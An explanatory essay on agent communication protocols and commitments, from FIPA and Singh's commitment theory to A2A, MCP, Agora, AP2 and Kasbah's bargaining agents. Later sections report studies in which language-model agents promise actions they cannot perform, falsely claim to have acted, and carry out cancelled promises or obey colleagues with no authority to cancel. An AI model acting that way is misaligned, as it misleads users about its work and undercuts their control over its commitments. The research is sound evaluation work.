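FIPA's definition of "agree" is a bigger problem for commerce. Under it, a seller's agent that agrees to deliver the plums only informs the buyer's agent that it intends to deliver them. FIPA's logic assumes that an agent keeps an intention until it succeeds or concludes that it can't, but the agent makes this commitment only to itself, so the buyer has no claim against the seller if the plums never arrive.

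### Beliefs that nobody could check

In the late 1990s, Munindar Singh and Michael Wooldridge objected that outsiders cannot check whether an agent meets a definition based on beliefs. If the plums turn out to be sold out, the seller's agent may have lied, or it may have relied on an old stock list. Only the lie breaks FIPA's rule, but the buyer sees the same message and finds no plums in either case. An agent could even break the rule by making a true statement that it believed was false.

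Wooldridge was particularly concerned with testing. To certify that a program follows FIPA's standard, a tester must be able to work out what the program believes. That may be feasible if the programmer built the agent around an explicit list of beliefs, but FIPA didn't require one. FIPA noted in its own document that a simple Java agent might hold its goals and intentions only "implicitly in the call stack and programming assumptions". Nobody had a general method for finding beliefs in such a program, even with the source code, so FIPA had no test for whether an agent complied with its standard.

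FIPA also left out insincere agents, the case that matters most in a market. It conceded in a footnote that agents might have reasons to be insincere, such as protecting confidential information, but put this "beyond the current scope of this specification". Singh proposed defining messages by the public commitments they create instead of by private beliefs. *G2CP* (Ben Khaled and Monticolo, 2026) takes up this idea for language-model agents.

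The objection applies at least as strongly to those agents. A seller's agent may write "I have checked our stock" without having checked, and its developer has no list of the agent's beliefs to consult. A log of the agent's tool calls would show whether it checked, but the log belongs to the seller.

### Vocabularies that did not match

The other failure concerned ontologies. A sender can name one in a message, but this helps only if the receiver already knows it. In one of FIPA's examples, an agent receives a question that uses an ontology named `www`, replies `not-understood`, and gives the unknown ontology as the reason. The message standard has no procedure for matching the two agents' vocabularies, though FIPA drafted a separate ontology service. Ben Khaled and Monticolo write that practical deployments still often struggled to work together.

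An error message is better than an undetected misunderstanding. Suppose two agents both use an ontology named `fruit-market`, but the seller's version defines `price` as the price per box and the buyer's defines it as the total. Each message is valid, so neither agent reports a problem, and the buyer of 50 boxes owes 50 times what its agent expected.

People could prevent this by agreeing on one vocabulary. O'Connor points out that Tom Gruber, whose Ontolingua system helped people write ontologies in the 1990s, left open the problem of how to reach that agreement. Reaching agreement is also a commercial problem, since competing sellers would have to spend time on a vocabulary that makes it easier for agents to compare them.

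### What people did with the standards

Developers used FIPA's work mostly as a message format. JADE, a free Java toolkit from Telecom Italia that became one of the most popular in agent research, gave programmers FIPA messages, a directory of agents and ready-made conversation patterns. It did not explicitly use the messages' formal meanings, according to the *Jade Semantics Add-on Programmer's guide*. The add-on provided some support for them. For example, it stopped agents from sending an "inform" whose content was an action instead of a statement. A number of other platforms also supported the format and left the formal meanings to extensions, according to PosoMAS's *Agend Communication Language (ACL)*, a reference page for developers.

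FIPA recommended roughly this, warning developers that using the formal meanings without an interaction protocol was "an extremely ambitious undertaking". A protocol makes the programmer's job much easier because the agent doesn't need to reason about anybody's beliefs. If the answer to a call for proposals is `propose`, the agent compares the price with its other offers, and if it is `refuse`, the agent tries the next seller.

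### A2A beside FIPA

Google's A2A protocol has a message envelope much like FIPA's but very little of the formal content. A buyer's agent could make its whole request in one English sentence: "Can you sell me 50 boxes of plums for under $10 a box?" The comparison below uses A2A as it stood in 2025.

| | FIPA message | A2A message |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of act | A performative from a list of 22 | No field; the receiver infers it from the content |
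| Sender | The agent's name | A role, either client or responding agent; ordinary web logins establish identity |
| Content | An expression in a formal language | One or more "parts": text, a file or structured data |
| Vocabulary | A named ontology | None required |
| Place in the conversation | Conversation and reply identifiers | Message, task and context identifiers |
| Deadline for a reply | Optional field | No standard field |
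| Order of messages | A named interaction protocol | The state of the task |

FIPA agents found each other through a directory that worked like the yellow pages. Each agent registered the type of service it offered and the ontologies, languages and protocols it could handle, and other agents searched by those fields. An A2A agent instead publishes an "agent card", usually at a standard address on its own website. The card gives the agent's name and web address, explains how to log in, and describes the agent's skills in ordinary language. A search of FIPA's directory for `fruit-seller` would miss an agent registered as `produce-vendor`, but a language model reading both agents' cards would probably match either one to a request for fruit. A2A did not come with a standard central directory, so a buyer's agent has to know which websites to visit or rely on somebody's registry. In both systems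 the agents describe themselves, so a listing is not evidence that an agent does its job well.

FIPA's interaction protocols set out which performatives may follow which. In the simplest one, the receiver of a request either refuses, or agrees and later reports success or failure. In FIPA's version of the contract net, agents answer a call for proposals with offers or refusals, the caller accepts or rejects each offer, and the winner reports the result. A2A tracks a job as a "task", whose states include submitted, working, input-required, completed, failed, canceled and rejected. These states show how the job is going, but none means "offer made" or "offer accepted". Two agents negotiating a purchase have to put their offers and acceptances in the message text, or use an extension that both support.

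The input-required state lets an agent pause and ask for something it needs. *Beyond Message Passing* (Yuan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the need for this with the instruction "Book a flight to Springfield". A human travel agent would ask which Springfield. A FIPA agent could also ask, but only if its programmer had foreseen the ambiguity, whereas a language model may notice it without help.

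Yuan and colleagues compared 18 current protocols and found that most are fairly mature at delivering messages and defining their format, but do much less to ensure that both sides understand them the same way. They rated A2A as one of the few with explicit support for clarifying questions and shared context, and gave it partial credit for verification. They also write that A2A does not determine whether two agents interpret a request the same way. Both statements can be true, because A2A lets an agent ask for clarification but doesn't ensure that the agent will recognise when it needs to.

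MCP covers the connection between an agent and its tools. A tool's server publishes a list of functions, each with a description and a schema that formally specifies its inputs. The agent chooses a function, sends inputs that fit the schema, and gets back a result or a standard error. MCP does not cover bargaining between agents or define what a function's name means. Yuan and colleagues give the example of a function named `book_flight`. Its schema can require a date, but it cannot ensure that both sides agree on what a booking is, such as whether it includes payment or only holds a seat. Yuan and colleagues gave MCP no credit for clarification, which seems a little harsh, since a 2025 revision lets a server request missing information from the user.

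Developers fill these gaps with prompts and custom code. Yuan and colleagues think this creates more work later, because each pair of systems ends up with its own private conventions that somebody has to maintain.

### Is plain language good enough?

Language models have something close to a shared vocabulary because companies train them on much the same kinds of text. Two models from rival companies can both interpret an order for 50 boxes of fruit at $9 each and calculate the total of $450. Marro, La Malfa and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Scalable Communication Protocol for Networks of Large Language Models* that this understanding makes communication independent of how each model works inside. A committee no longer needs to spend months defining `price`, at least for everyday goods. If a seller's prices exclude delivery, its agent can add that in a sentence, which a FIPA agent could do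 only if the ontology had a term for it.

La Malfa and colleagues, who had criticised the new field for ignoring the old one, think that plain language is a poor default. They give three reasons:

- It is ambiguous. "A car is coming" might be information, a warning or an order to move.
- It is expensive, because a large model has to write and read every message.
- It is hard to inspect. When an agent misreads a sentence, no error appears, and an engineer may have trouble finding where things went wrong.

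They would keep plain language for first contact and for dealing with errors, and use structured formats for whatever ordinary code can handle. They also consider the objection that developers can cut the cost. One method they cite reduces the text that agents exchange by 28% to 73%, but the savings depend on an expensive optimisation that does not transfer between tasks. Cheaper models would weaken the cost argument more generally, but not the other two arguments.

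In slides for the same paper, La Malfa and colleagues describe KQML and FIPA's language as unambiguous, which is too generous. FIPA's plum message is clearly a call for proposals, but it is ambiguous about how much the buyer is willing to pay. A performative specifies what kind of act a message performs, but not what its words mean. Language models are strongest at handling vocabulary, which is a reason to use them together with performatives.

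O'Connor also argues that if agents can send each other anything, no monitor can reliably work out what they have agreed to. This is probably too pessimistic for simple deals, since a person or another model can usually understand a short exchange about plums. It is more convincing for long exchanges, or for agents that try to hide something.

### What happened when researchers compared them

Ben Khaled and Monticolo tested structured and free-form messages on the same task. Their agents diagnosed faults in a hydraulic press using a knowledge graph, a database of 1,247 parts, faults, repair procedures and other items with labelled links between them. In their protocol, G2CP, an agent sends a performative such as REQUEST with an exact search, instead of a sentence like "find the repair procedure for the worn bearing". The search starts at the bearing, follows the links labelled "addressed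 by" for one step, and returns whatever they lead to.

The researchers ran 500 synthetic queries through G2CP and three alternatives. In the first, agents wrote to each other in free text. In the second, they exchanged JSON, a common format for structured data. The third was a single agent that did everything itself. All four systems used the same database and the same models, GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B.

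| | Free text | JSON | Single agent | G2CP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries answered correctly | 67% | 74% | 71% | 90% |
| Claims without support in the database | 23% | 18% | 14% | 2% |
| Failures that came from miscommunication | 31% | 19% | 0% | 0% |
| Tokens per query | 2,847 | 2,134 | 1,456 | 768 |
| Response time in seconds | 4.2 | 3.8 | 2.1 | 2.9 |

(It is unclear what the single agent's token count covers, since the researchers say they counted only messages between agents.)

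They also tested both approaches on 21 real cases from two companies. Agents using G2CP made the correct diagnosis in 18 cases, compared with 11 for agents using free text. Maintenance technicians rated their trust in G2CP at 4.5 out of 5, against 2.7 for free text, and liked being able to trace each recommendation back through the database. This supports La Malfa and colleagues' point about inspection.

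The message format probably explains only part of the gain. Switching from free text to JSON improved accuracy by 7 percentage points, and G2CP added another 16. But G2CP's agents also had more precise instructions about how to search. When the researchers removed the setting for how many links to follow, accuracy fell from 90% to 74%, no better than with JSON. The single agent also did slightly better than the free-text team, so dividing the work may have been a mistake. The models are also old by now, and newer ones would presumably misread fewer messages.

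The shared database is the main weakness of this evidence when applied to an open market. Experts had already decided what every term in it referred to, so the agents could never disagree about vocabulary. Ben Khaled and Monticolo estimate that building such a database takes 200 to 500 hours. One company can do that for its own machines, but a thousand fruit sellers and their customers would first have to agree on whose database to use.

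Agora, the system of Marro and colleagues, doesn't need a shared vocabulary at the start:

1. Two agents begin in plain language.
2. If they keep having the same kind of exchange, their models negotiate a format and describe it in a plain-text "protocol document".
3. Each model can then write code that handles its side of later exchanges, so that neither has to run the model for every message.
4. If the code fails, the agents return to plain language.

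Each document has an identifier computed from its exact text, so other agents can find it and know that they have the same version.

In a small demonstration, a tour company's agent asked another agent for weather forecasts. The two programs worked out a tiny ontology by themselves, in which a request would contain a place and a date, and a reply would contain the temperature in Celsius, the rainfall in millimetres and one of four words for the weather. Negotiating it and writing the code cost $0.043 in model fees, while an average exchange in plain language cost $0.020, so the effort paid off by the third use.

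Marro and colleagues then built a network of 100 agents, in which 85 assistants sent 1,000 requests to 15 service agents for tasks such as booking hotel rooms, calling taxis and delivering food. The whole run cost $7.67 with Agora and $36.23 with plain language alone. The conditions suited Agora, because the assistants received their tasks as structured data and some of them sent far more requests than others. The comparison covers cost but not accuracy, so it shows that agents can save money by inventing their own formats, but not whether they make fewer mistakes.

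O'Connor's CBCL is the most formal of the three. The name, Common Business Communication Language, comes from a 1982 proposal by the AI pioneer John McCarthy, who hoped that programs able to order only by stock number could later learn to ask about specifications and prices. CBCL has eight fixed performatives, such as `tell` and `ask`. Agents can also send each other "dialects", which are sets of new message types defined in terms of existing ones. The receiver checks a dialect against three rules before installing it:

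- No definition may refer to itself, directly or by way of other definitions.
- The dialect must stay within fixed limits on size, nesting and processing time.
- It may not redefine the eight basic performatives.

O'Connor used the proof checker Lean to prove that the program that reads messages always finishes and accepts exactly the messages that the grammar allows. Reading and checking a simple message takes less than a millionth of a second, so this kind of safety adds almost no delay. CBCL also rejected or halted several attacks, including a definition that would have expanded forever.

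But O'Connor did not compare CBCL with free-form messages on any task, so the work provides no evidence that agents get more done with it. The proofs guarantee that two agents will divide a message into the same parts, but the agents may still mean different things by `price`. O'Connor acknowledges this and suggests that whoever writes a dialect include worked examples that the receiver can run to check that it gets the same results. A `tell` message can still carry any quoted text, including hostile instructions to a language model. A dialect also cannot add up the items on an invoice, an awkward limit for a business language, so agents need separate code for that.

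Agora's approach looks the most promising for agents with different owners, although Marro and colleagues tested it only on agents that had no reason to mislead each other. Two agents can establish in plain language that a price is per box and includes delivery, then record the terms in a fixed format. The fixed format is most useful for details that somebody may have to check later, such as the quantity, price, deadline and whether the other side accepted. If a seller's agent replies "Sounds good, we can probably do $9", that might be an acceptance or only encouragement, and A2A has no standard field to settle which. FIPA's `accept-proposal` label would at least make clear which act the sender meant. But FIPA defined acceptance, too, as a statement about the sender's intentions, so the label is of little use to a buyer without a separate rule about what each side then owes.

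## Can an agent make a promise that binds anyone?

Munindar Singh proposed defining messages by public commitments, which gives a rule for what each side owes. A seller's agent that makes an offer has to honour it, and an agent that states a fact has to answer for its truth. In *Commitments in multiagent systems*, Singh calls an obligation to do something a practical commitment and an obligation to stand by a claim a dialectical commitment.

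These obligations don't depend on what the agent or its owner privately wants. Singh's example is an airline that sells 120 tickets for a plane with 100 seats. The airline cannot have the goal of boarding all 120 people, and it may expect 20 of them not to turn up, but it has still made a commitment to every ticket holder. If 110 arrive, the ten left behind have a claim against the airline.

### The parts of a commitment

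In *A First-Order Formalization of Commitments and Goals for Planning* (2013), Meneguzzi, Telang and Singh write a commitment as C(debtor, creditor, antecedent, consequent). The debtor commits to the creditor to bring about the consequent if the antecedent holds. An offer of plums might be C(seller, buyer, the buyer accepts, 50 boxes arrive by Friday).

Singh (1999), in *An ontology for commitments in multiagent systems*, listed six operations on commitments:

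| Operation | Effect | Who performs it |
|---|---|---|
| Create | The commitment comes into force | Debtor |
| Discharge | The debtor does what it promised | Debtor |
| Cancel | The debtor backs out | Debtor |
| Release | The debtor no longer owes anything | Creditor, or the group whose rules apply |
| Delegate | Another agent becomes the debtor | New debtor, or the group |
| Assign | Another agent becomes the creditor | Creditor, or the group |

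An agent can usually perform these operations just by sending a message. Discharge is the exception, since a seller that has promised plums must actually deliver them.

Delegation is risky for the creditor, because a seller could pass its debts to a company about to go bankrupt. In Singh's 1999 list, the new debtor or the group performs the delegation, and neither needs the creditor's consent. Singh's 2019 course slides, *Service-Oriented Computing*, address this risk by keeping the original debtor ultimately responsible.

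At any moment a commitment is in one of several states. The main ones are:

- conditional: the antecedent is not yet true, so the debtor doesn't have to act
- detached: the antecedent is true, and the debtor now owes the consequent
- satisfied: the consequent has come true
- expired: the antecedent can no longer come true, for instance because an offer has run out
- terminated: the creditor released the debtor, or the debtor cancelled while the commitment was still conditional
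- violated: the commitment became detached, and the debtor then cancelled or failed to deliver

A seller can therefore withdraw an offer freely before anyone accepts it, but withdrawing it afterwards is a breach.

### One purchase, and one breach

Suppose a seller's agent offers 50 boxes of plums at $9 a box, with payment after delivery. Each side makes one commitment.

| Event | Seller's commitment to deliver by Friday | Buyer's commitment to pay $450 |
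|---|---|---|
| The seller's agent makes the offer | Conditional on acceptance | None |
| The buyer's agent accepts | Detached: the seller owes the plums | Conditional on delivery by Friday |
| The plums arrive on Thursday | Satisfied | Detached: the buyer owes $450 |
| The buyer pays | Satisfied | Satisfied |

Suppose Friday ends and no plums have arrived. The seller's commitment is detached and the deadline has passed, so the seller has violated it. The buyer's commitment expires because the plums can no longer arrive on time, and the buyer keeps the $450. An outsider can establish all this from the two messages and the delivery record. It doesn't matter whether the seller's agent lied about its stock or relied on an old list.

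A seller that expects to miss the deadline can ask the buyer for a release. Singh (2007) points out in *Formalizing Communication Protocols for Multiagent Systems* that a debtor who cancels may face penalties, while a release carries none. The seller can also cancel and promise something else, such as 60 boxes on Monday. The notation can also represent partial performance. If the buyer pays $200 after delivery, a commitment to pay $250 replaces the commitment to pay $450.

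### Why the order of messages can change

Singh and Pınar Yolum used commitments to make trading protocols more flexible. Their example was NetBill, an early system for selling software and documents online. In their simplified version, a sale always goes through the same steps:

1. The customer asks for a quote.
2. The merchant sends one.
3. The customer accepts it.
4. The merchant sends the goods in encrypted form.
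5. The customer sends a payment order.
6. The merchant sends a receipt, which lets the customer decrypt the goods.

A program that allows only this sequence will reject some sensible deals. Yolum and Singh's *Commitment Machines* gives three examples. A merchant might send a quote that nobody asked for, as an advertisement. A customer who trusts the merchant might accept without first discussing the price. Or a merchant might send the goods before the customer has agreed to buy them, as in a free trial.

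A commitment machine has no fixed list of steps. Its designer defines what each message does to the parties' commitments and which outcomes are acceptable, and the agents infer which moves will get them there. Yolum and Singh (2002), in *Flexible Protocol Specification and Execution*, show how the free trial works:

1. The merchant sends the encrypted goods, which commits it to send a receipt if the customer pays. The customer has promised nothing and owes nothing.
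2. The customer decides to pay. The merchant's commitment becomes detached, so the merchant now owes a receipt.
3. The merchant sends the receipt, and no commitment remains open.

The customer gets usable goods and the merchant gets the money, as in the standard sequence. If the customer never pays, nobody has broken a promise, because the merchant's commitment was only conditional. To check for a breach, Yolum and Singh look for detached commitments that are still open at the end, since the debtor in each has not done its part.

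Reasoning about commitments during a sale takes computing time, so Yolum and Singh also showed how to convert a commitment machine into an ordinary program with fixed transitions. They proved that the converted program allows only sequences that the original allows.

But NetBill's designers had a reason for their strict order. According to *The Protocol*, a technical description of NetBill, the merchant sends the customer's signed payment order to the bank together with the decryption key. The merchant therefore can't collect the money while holding back the key, and the customer can't use the goods without paying. Yolum and Singh objected that treating everyone as untrustworthy wastes effort when the parties already trust each other. That is a good argument for regular customers, but a stranger who pays first may still lose the money, even if the commitment machine correctly identifies the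 merchant as in breach.

### Who enforces a commitment?

Singh's 1999 definition also gave each commitment a context, the group whose rules apply to it. Singh described the context as a "court of appeals" for disputes between debtor and creditor. In an eBay sale, the context is eBay, which can penalise a seller who doesn't ship.

Researchers in Barcelona built electronic institutions, software marketplaces that enforce their own rules. An early one copied a Spanish fish auction. Outside agents communicated through "governors", programs supplied by the institution that passed on only the messages its rules allowed at that point. If an agent tried to bid after the auction had closed, its governor would block the bid.

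Singh uses "regimentation" for designs that make it impossible to break a rule. He considers commitments mostly unnecessary in such systems, since nobody needs a promise from an agent that has no choice. Regimentation works well for bids, which exist only as messages. But a governor cannot make a grower pick plums, so a market in physical goods also needs penalties such as a bad rating or a lost deposit.

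Developers have been slow to adopt any of this. Chopra, Baldoni and colleagues still found in *Azorus* that the usual methods for programming agents did not adequately support reasoning about commitments.

### Promises an agent cannot keep

Because programmers wrote their agents by hand, Singh and Yolum could assume that the programmer knew what the agent could do and gave it a reliable record of its promises, and that some person or company was answerable if it failed. A language-model agent may be wrong about its own abilities or lose track of what it has promised. Two research teams with some of the same members, both led from Kean University, tested for these problems in 2026.

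Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Commitments*, studied promises that an agent has no means of keeping. A chatbot that says "I will remind you tomorrow" makes one if it runs only when the user writes to it. The researchers collected 293 requests for later action, such as a reminder to pay the rent, and gave them to four fairly small open-weight models. They counted a reply as a failure if it did any of the following:

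- promised something the agent could not do
- claimed that the agent had done something it had not done
- promised something the agent could do, but without using the tool needed to arrange it

With no tools and no information about their own limits, the models failed in 45.9% of replies. They made an impossible promise in 37.2% and falsely reported an action as done in 8.7%. Basic tools such as a clock and a calculator reduced the failure rate to 32.8%, and adding a scheduler reduced it to 14.8%. Adding a memory tool instead of the scheduler reduced it only to 28.8%, partly because models often reported saving a preference when they hadn't.

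OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, a much stronger model, failed in only 4.4% of replies without tools. It usually declined or explained how users could do the task themselves. GPT-6.1 Sol also graded all the replies, including its own, so the comparison is less reliable.

The 45.9% figure is probably too high for ordinary use. The researchers wrote just over half of the requests from templates, and the models failed on these about twice as often as on requests taken from real voice-assistant commands. The automatic judge was also stricter than the human judges. Tang and colleagues calculate that the rate would still be at least 31.5% without the failures that people would probably have disputed.

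They tried three fixes on the small models. The table shows the changes in percentage points.

| Fix | Failures with no tools | Failures with a scheduler | Wrongly refused requests with a scheduler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the model when it runs and what it remembers | −20.9 | −0.1 | +1.9 |
| Also tell it to use the right tool or decline | −40.6 | −4.4 | +8.8 |
| Check each reply and have the model rewrite the bad ones | −42.5 | −12.5 | +0.8 |

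Checking and rewriting the agent's replies worked best, but it only corrects what the agent tells the user. If the agent forgot to schedule a reminder, rewriting the reply removes the promise of one, but the user still doesn't get the reminder.

Tang and colleagues can detect an empty promise from a single reply and a list of the agent's tools. Detection is harder in commerce, where a promise to deliver plums by Friday also depends on the harvest and the lorry. Under Singh's theory, an agent that can't keep a promise is still committed to it. The overbooked airline, for example, was still committed to the passengers it had no seats for.

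### Who may cancel an agent's promise?

*Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models follow the rule for releases. In one scenario, Alice asks her team's assistant to book a room once the meeting agenda is final, and the assistant promises to. Someone later tells it not to book the room. After some unrelated messages, the agenda becomes final, and the assistant has to decide whether to book.

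Only Alice, someone she has named to decide, or someone the employer's policy authorises can release the assistant. Her manager can't do so by default. Wei and colleagues wrote 1,440 episodes that varied who cancelled, how clearly they did it and how long the assistant had to wait. They ran six models, used 360 of the episodes to tune the prompts and the judge, and reported results on the other 1,080.

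The models made two opposite mistakes. Some smaller models carried out promises that Alice had cancelled. Qwen3.5-9B did this in 69% of runs after she cancelled directly. It would acknowledge her message, then book the room anyway a few turns later. Larger models followed Alice's cancellations but also obeyed a colleague who had no right to cancel. When that colleague told them directly to drop the promise, Qwen3.8-27B did so in 89% of runs and GPT-6.1 Sol in 83%.

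Most models also went ahead with a promise Alice had cancelled if a colleague then told them to. Five of the six did so in 67% to 100% of runs, while GPT-6.1 Sol did so in 8%.

Adding a paragraph to the prompt about who may cancel largely stopped the larger models from obeying the wrong people, but it did not stop the smaller ones from carrying out cancelled promises. Some models did this more often when given a record of whom each promise was owed to. Gemma's rate rose from 53% to 74%, apparently because the record still listed the promise as open after Alice had cancelled it. Adding releases to the record lowered the rate to 32%.

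The researchers, who knew the right answers, supplied these records. Wei and colleagues then had the agents keep their own ledger of promises, creditors and changes of status. The table gives percentages of runs. A run counted as accurate only if it also included telling Alice in certain cases, such as when her chosen delegate cancelled.

| Model | Carried out a cancelled promise: no ledger | With a ledger | Accurate overall: release rule only | Rule and ledger |
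|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 67 | 6 | 44 | 48 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 53 | 4 | 59 | 67 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 24 | 35 | 40 |
| gpt-6-luna | 21 | 0 | 49 | 83 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 4 | 0 | 63 | 73 |

(The first two columns of figures are for agents without the release rule. GPT-6.1 Sol never carried out a cancelled promise, so the researchers left it out of this test.)

The ledger alone was not enough, because without the release rule the agents recorded 42% to 85% of unauthorised cancellations as valid. Accuracy was highest with both, but the improvement over the rule alone was statistically clear only for gpt-6-luna.

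The ledger is a simple version of the record Singh had in mind, and the paragraph about cancelling is Singh's release rule in plain English. The results suggest that both are useful for language-model agents, even though they work very differently from the agents Singh wrote about. The test was easier than a market in one respect, because the people in it were colleagues with no reason to cheat. A dishonest seller might forge a release from the buyer or leave a promise out of its own ledger. *The Civilization Framework* (Liu, 2026) proposes that both sides keep a record and sign important changes, which would make such cheating easier to detect.

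### Who has to pay when an agent breaks a promise?

A program has no money of its own and cannot be sued, so a ledger is of limited use unless a person or company is responsible for the agent. Liu argues that the law long ago settled who is responsible. Statutes from the 1990s onwards attribute an automated agent's acts to whoever uses it, and a 2024 United Nations model law on automated contracting does the same.

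In the United States, the main state law is the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) of 1999, which every state except New York has adopted. Under Section 14, two parties' electronic agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what the agents did. A person can also form a contract with a company's electronic agent. Ordinary contract law determines the terms. If two agents agree in plain English on 50 boxes at $9, the lack of a formal language doesn't by itself prevent a binding contract.

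UETA's drafters mainly had programs with preset rules in mind. In their official comments, they anticipated that agents might one day act autonomously, and left courts to adapt the definition. UETA also has a rule about mistakes, but it mostly protects a person who makes an error while dealing with someone else's agent, such as typing 500 instead of 50, and gets no chance to correct it. It doesn't give a company an easy way to get out of the contract when its own agent offers plums at $0.90 a box. The company would have to rely on general contract law, for example by arguing that the buyer must have known the price was a mistake.

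The best-known case about a chatbot's promise is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia decided in February 2024. Jake Moffatt needed to fly to a grandmother's funeral and asked the airline's chatbot about reduced bereavement fares. It replied that customers could apply for the discount up to 90 days after the airline issued the ticket. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied afterwards, but Air Canada refused because its actual policy did not allow discounts after travel.

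Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called that argument "a remarkable submission". It also rejected the argument that Moffatt should have checked the correct policy elsewhere on the website, and ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

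The tribunal found negligent misrepresentation because Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make sure its chatbot was accurate, and Moffatt had lost money by relying on it. It did not hold that the chatbot had formed a contract. In Singh's terms, this was closer to a dialectical commitment than a practical one, because the airline had to answer for a false claim. The tribunal's decisions do not bind other courts, but the case shows how hard it can be for a company to avoid responsibility for what its agent says.

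### Signed mandates

Even when the law is clear, a shopper and a merchant may disagree about what the shopper told the agent to buy. Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, in September 2025 to provide evidence for such disputes. It uses mandates, which are digitally signed records that nobody can alter without invalidating the signature. The version Google launched had two main ways to authorise a purchase:

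- If the shopper is present, the merchant signs a cart with the exact items and price, and the shopper approves it by signing a cart mandate.
- If the shopper will be away, the shopper signs an intent mandate in advance. It describes what the agent may buy and under what conditions, and it has an expiry date.

A separate payment mandate tells the bank and card network that an agent was involved.

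The signed cart resembles a pair of commitments. The merchant commits to supply the items at the stated price if the shopper pays, and the shopper authorises the payment. Each side can prove what the other agreed to without knowing how the agent works, as Singh wanted. An intent mandate is more like a permission. A shopper who signs one to buy plums has authorised the agent to spend money, but owes nothing to any seller until the agent buys them.

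AP2 covers only the early part of a commitment's life cycle. It can establish that the shopper authorised the payment, but it doesn't track whether the plums arrive or what the merchant owes if they are late. It has no general way to release the merchant from the commitment or delegate the delivery to another supplier. Refunds and disputes depend on the merchant's terms, the card network's rules and ordinary law.

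A signature also can't show that the agent understood its instructions. If a shopper signs an intent mandate for "50 boxes of plums for under $10 a box", the agent might buy boxes half the size the shopper had in mind. The purchase would fit the mandate's wording, so the shopper would have trouble proving that the agent had made a mistake.

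## How were agents expected to bargain, and how do they bargain now?

A signed mandate can cap what an agent spends, but the agent still has to decide what to offer first and when to concede. Agents in Kasbah, the MIT Media Lab's marketplace, used a simple formula to make these decisions.

### How a Kasbah agent set its price

Chavez and Maes, in *Kasbah*, describe the first version, from 1996. A seller filled in a form with a desired price, a lowest acceptable price and a deadline, and chose one of three curves for moving between the two prices. A buyer did the same with a highest acceptable price. Smith (1998), in *Kasbah@MIT*, gives the formula behind the curves. A seller's agent asks for

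*D* − *f*ⁿ × (*D* − *L*)

where *D* is the desired price, *L* is the limit and *f* is the fraction of the time that has passed. The power *n* is 1 for an "anxious" agent, 2 for a "moderately anxious" one and 3 for a "patient" one. A buyer's price rises by the same rule. Every agent starts at its desired price and reaches its limit at the deadline, but a patient agent makes most of its concessions near the end. Halfway through, a seller's agent with a desired price of 100 and a limit of 50 asks for 75 if it is anxious, 87.50 if it is moderately anxious and 93.75 if it is patient.

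Chavez and Maes printed the log of one test sale, for an ace of spades. The seller's agent could lower its price from 100 to 50 over 226 seconds. One buyer's agent was set to buy any spade and could raise its offer from 70 to 110 over 286 seconds. Another was set to buy any ace and could raise its offer from 50 to 85 over 226 seconds. All three used the "anxious" curve, which changes the price at a constant rate.

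| Seconds (approximate) | Seller asks | Spade buyer offers | Ace buyer offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 70 | 50 |
| 20 | 96 | 73 | 53 |
| 39 | 91 | 75 | 56 |
| 58 | 87 | 78 | 59 |
| 77 | 83 | 81 | 62 |
| 96 | 79 | accepts 79 | |

According to the formula, the spade buyer's agent would have paid 83 at that point. The seller's agent didn't find this out because it made an offer before asking for the buyer's price. In a version that MIT tested later that year, agents asked first, which would have earned this seller another 4. If the seller had chosen the patient curve and the buyer had kept the anxious one, their prices would have crossed about 40 seconds later, at about 89, unless the buyer had found another spade first.

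### What happened when people used it

In *A Real-Life Experiment in Creating an Agent Marketplace*, Chavez, Dreilinger and colleagues report on a six-hour trial at a Media Lab symposium in October 1996. Each of the 171 guests got three objects and 50 "bits" of play money. A bottle of wine cost 70 bits at the end of the day, so guests had a reason to trade. They created 625 agents, of which 510 made deals. The success rate may be inflated, because the organisers added their own agents shortly before closing to get rid of leftover goods.

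The choice of curve strongly affected prices. For mugs, anxious buying agents paid about 45 on average, while "frugal" ones, which used the patient curve, paid about 25. Chavez and colleagues expected frugal agents to make fewer deals, but for most goods they had the highest success rate, possibly because people were haggling by hand. Users changed or deleted their agents 6.5 times on average, and some skipped talks to watch their agents.

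Some guests' agents bought more than their owners could pay for. Each agent kept to its own limit, but none had data on how much money its owner had left.

MIT had simplified the agents for this trial because early users were uncomfortable with behaviour they could not predict. But users also wanted agents with more sense. In an earlier test with playing cards, people were disappointed when an agent accepted an offer while a better one was available. Chavez and Maes also found that many users would rather let the agent work out the desired price. The two researchers compared this to telling an estate agent that a house is taking too long to sell, without having to ask for a switch "from a cubic price decay to a linear one".

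A trial of agents trading used books and music for real money began at MIT in February 1998. Smith reports that 719 people joined, but they completed so few transactions that the results were "quantitatively inconclusive". The main problem seems to have been a shortage of things that many people wanted. The agents also had trouble recognising what was for sale. They compared titles letter by letter and accepted a match of about two-thirds, which allowed for spelling mistakes but could confuse "physics" with "psychics", so they had to ask their owners before closing a deal.

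### Playing against other programs and against people

Other researchers tried cleverer strategies. In the Trading Agent Competition, first held in 2000, each program bought flights, hotel rooms and event tickets for eight simulated travellers while seven rival programs competed for the same rooms. Most entrants kept revising their bids. The winner in 2001, livingagents, planned all its trips at the start, bought the flights immediately, bid very high for the hotel rooms and ignored hotel prices after that. All winners in a hotel auction paid the same price, so the high bids added little to what livingagents paid as long as its rivals bid sensibly.

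The livingagents strategy worked well only when few others used it. Peter Stone's team, whose own program had come a close second, later ran games with seven imitations of livingagents. The imitations pushed hotel prices so high that their own scores were far below zero.

In 2001, an IBM team that included Jeffrey Kephart had six agents and six people trade in the same market, where anyone could make or accept an offer at any time, as on a stock exchange. The agents earned about 20% more than the people. So hand-written programs could already outbargain people when price was the only issue and each trader knew exactly what every unit was worth.

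These systems could rely on several simplifying assumptions. The owner's wishes were already expressed as numbers, and a programmer or user had chosen the strategy in advance. The agent worked only for its owner, and the other side could send it little except prices and answers. Researchers also generally expected one agent's mistake to hurt only one owner. All of these assumptions are less safe for language-model agents, though agents are much more useful when owners don't have to express their wishes as numbers.

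### Preferences in conversation

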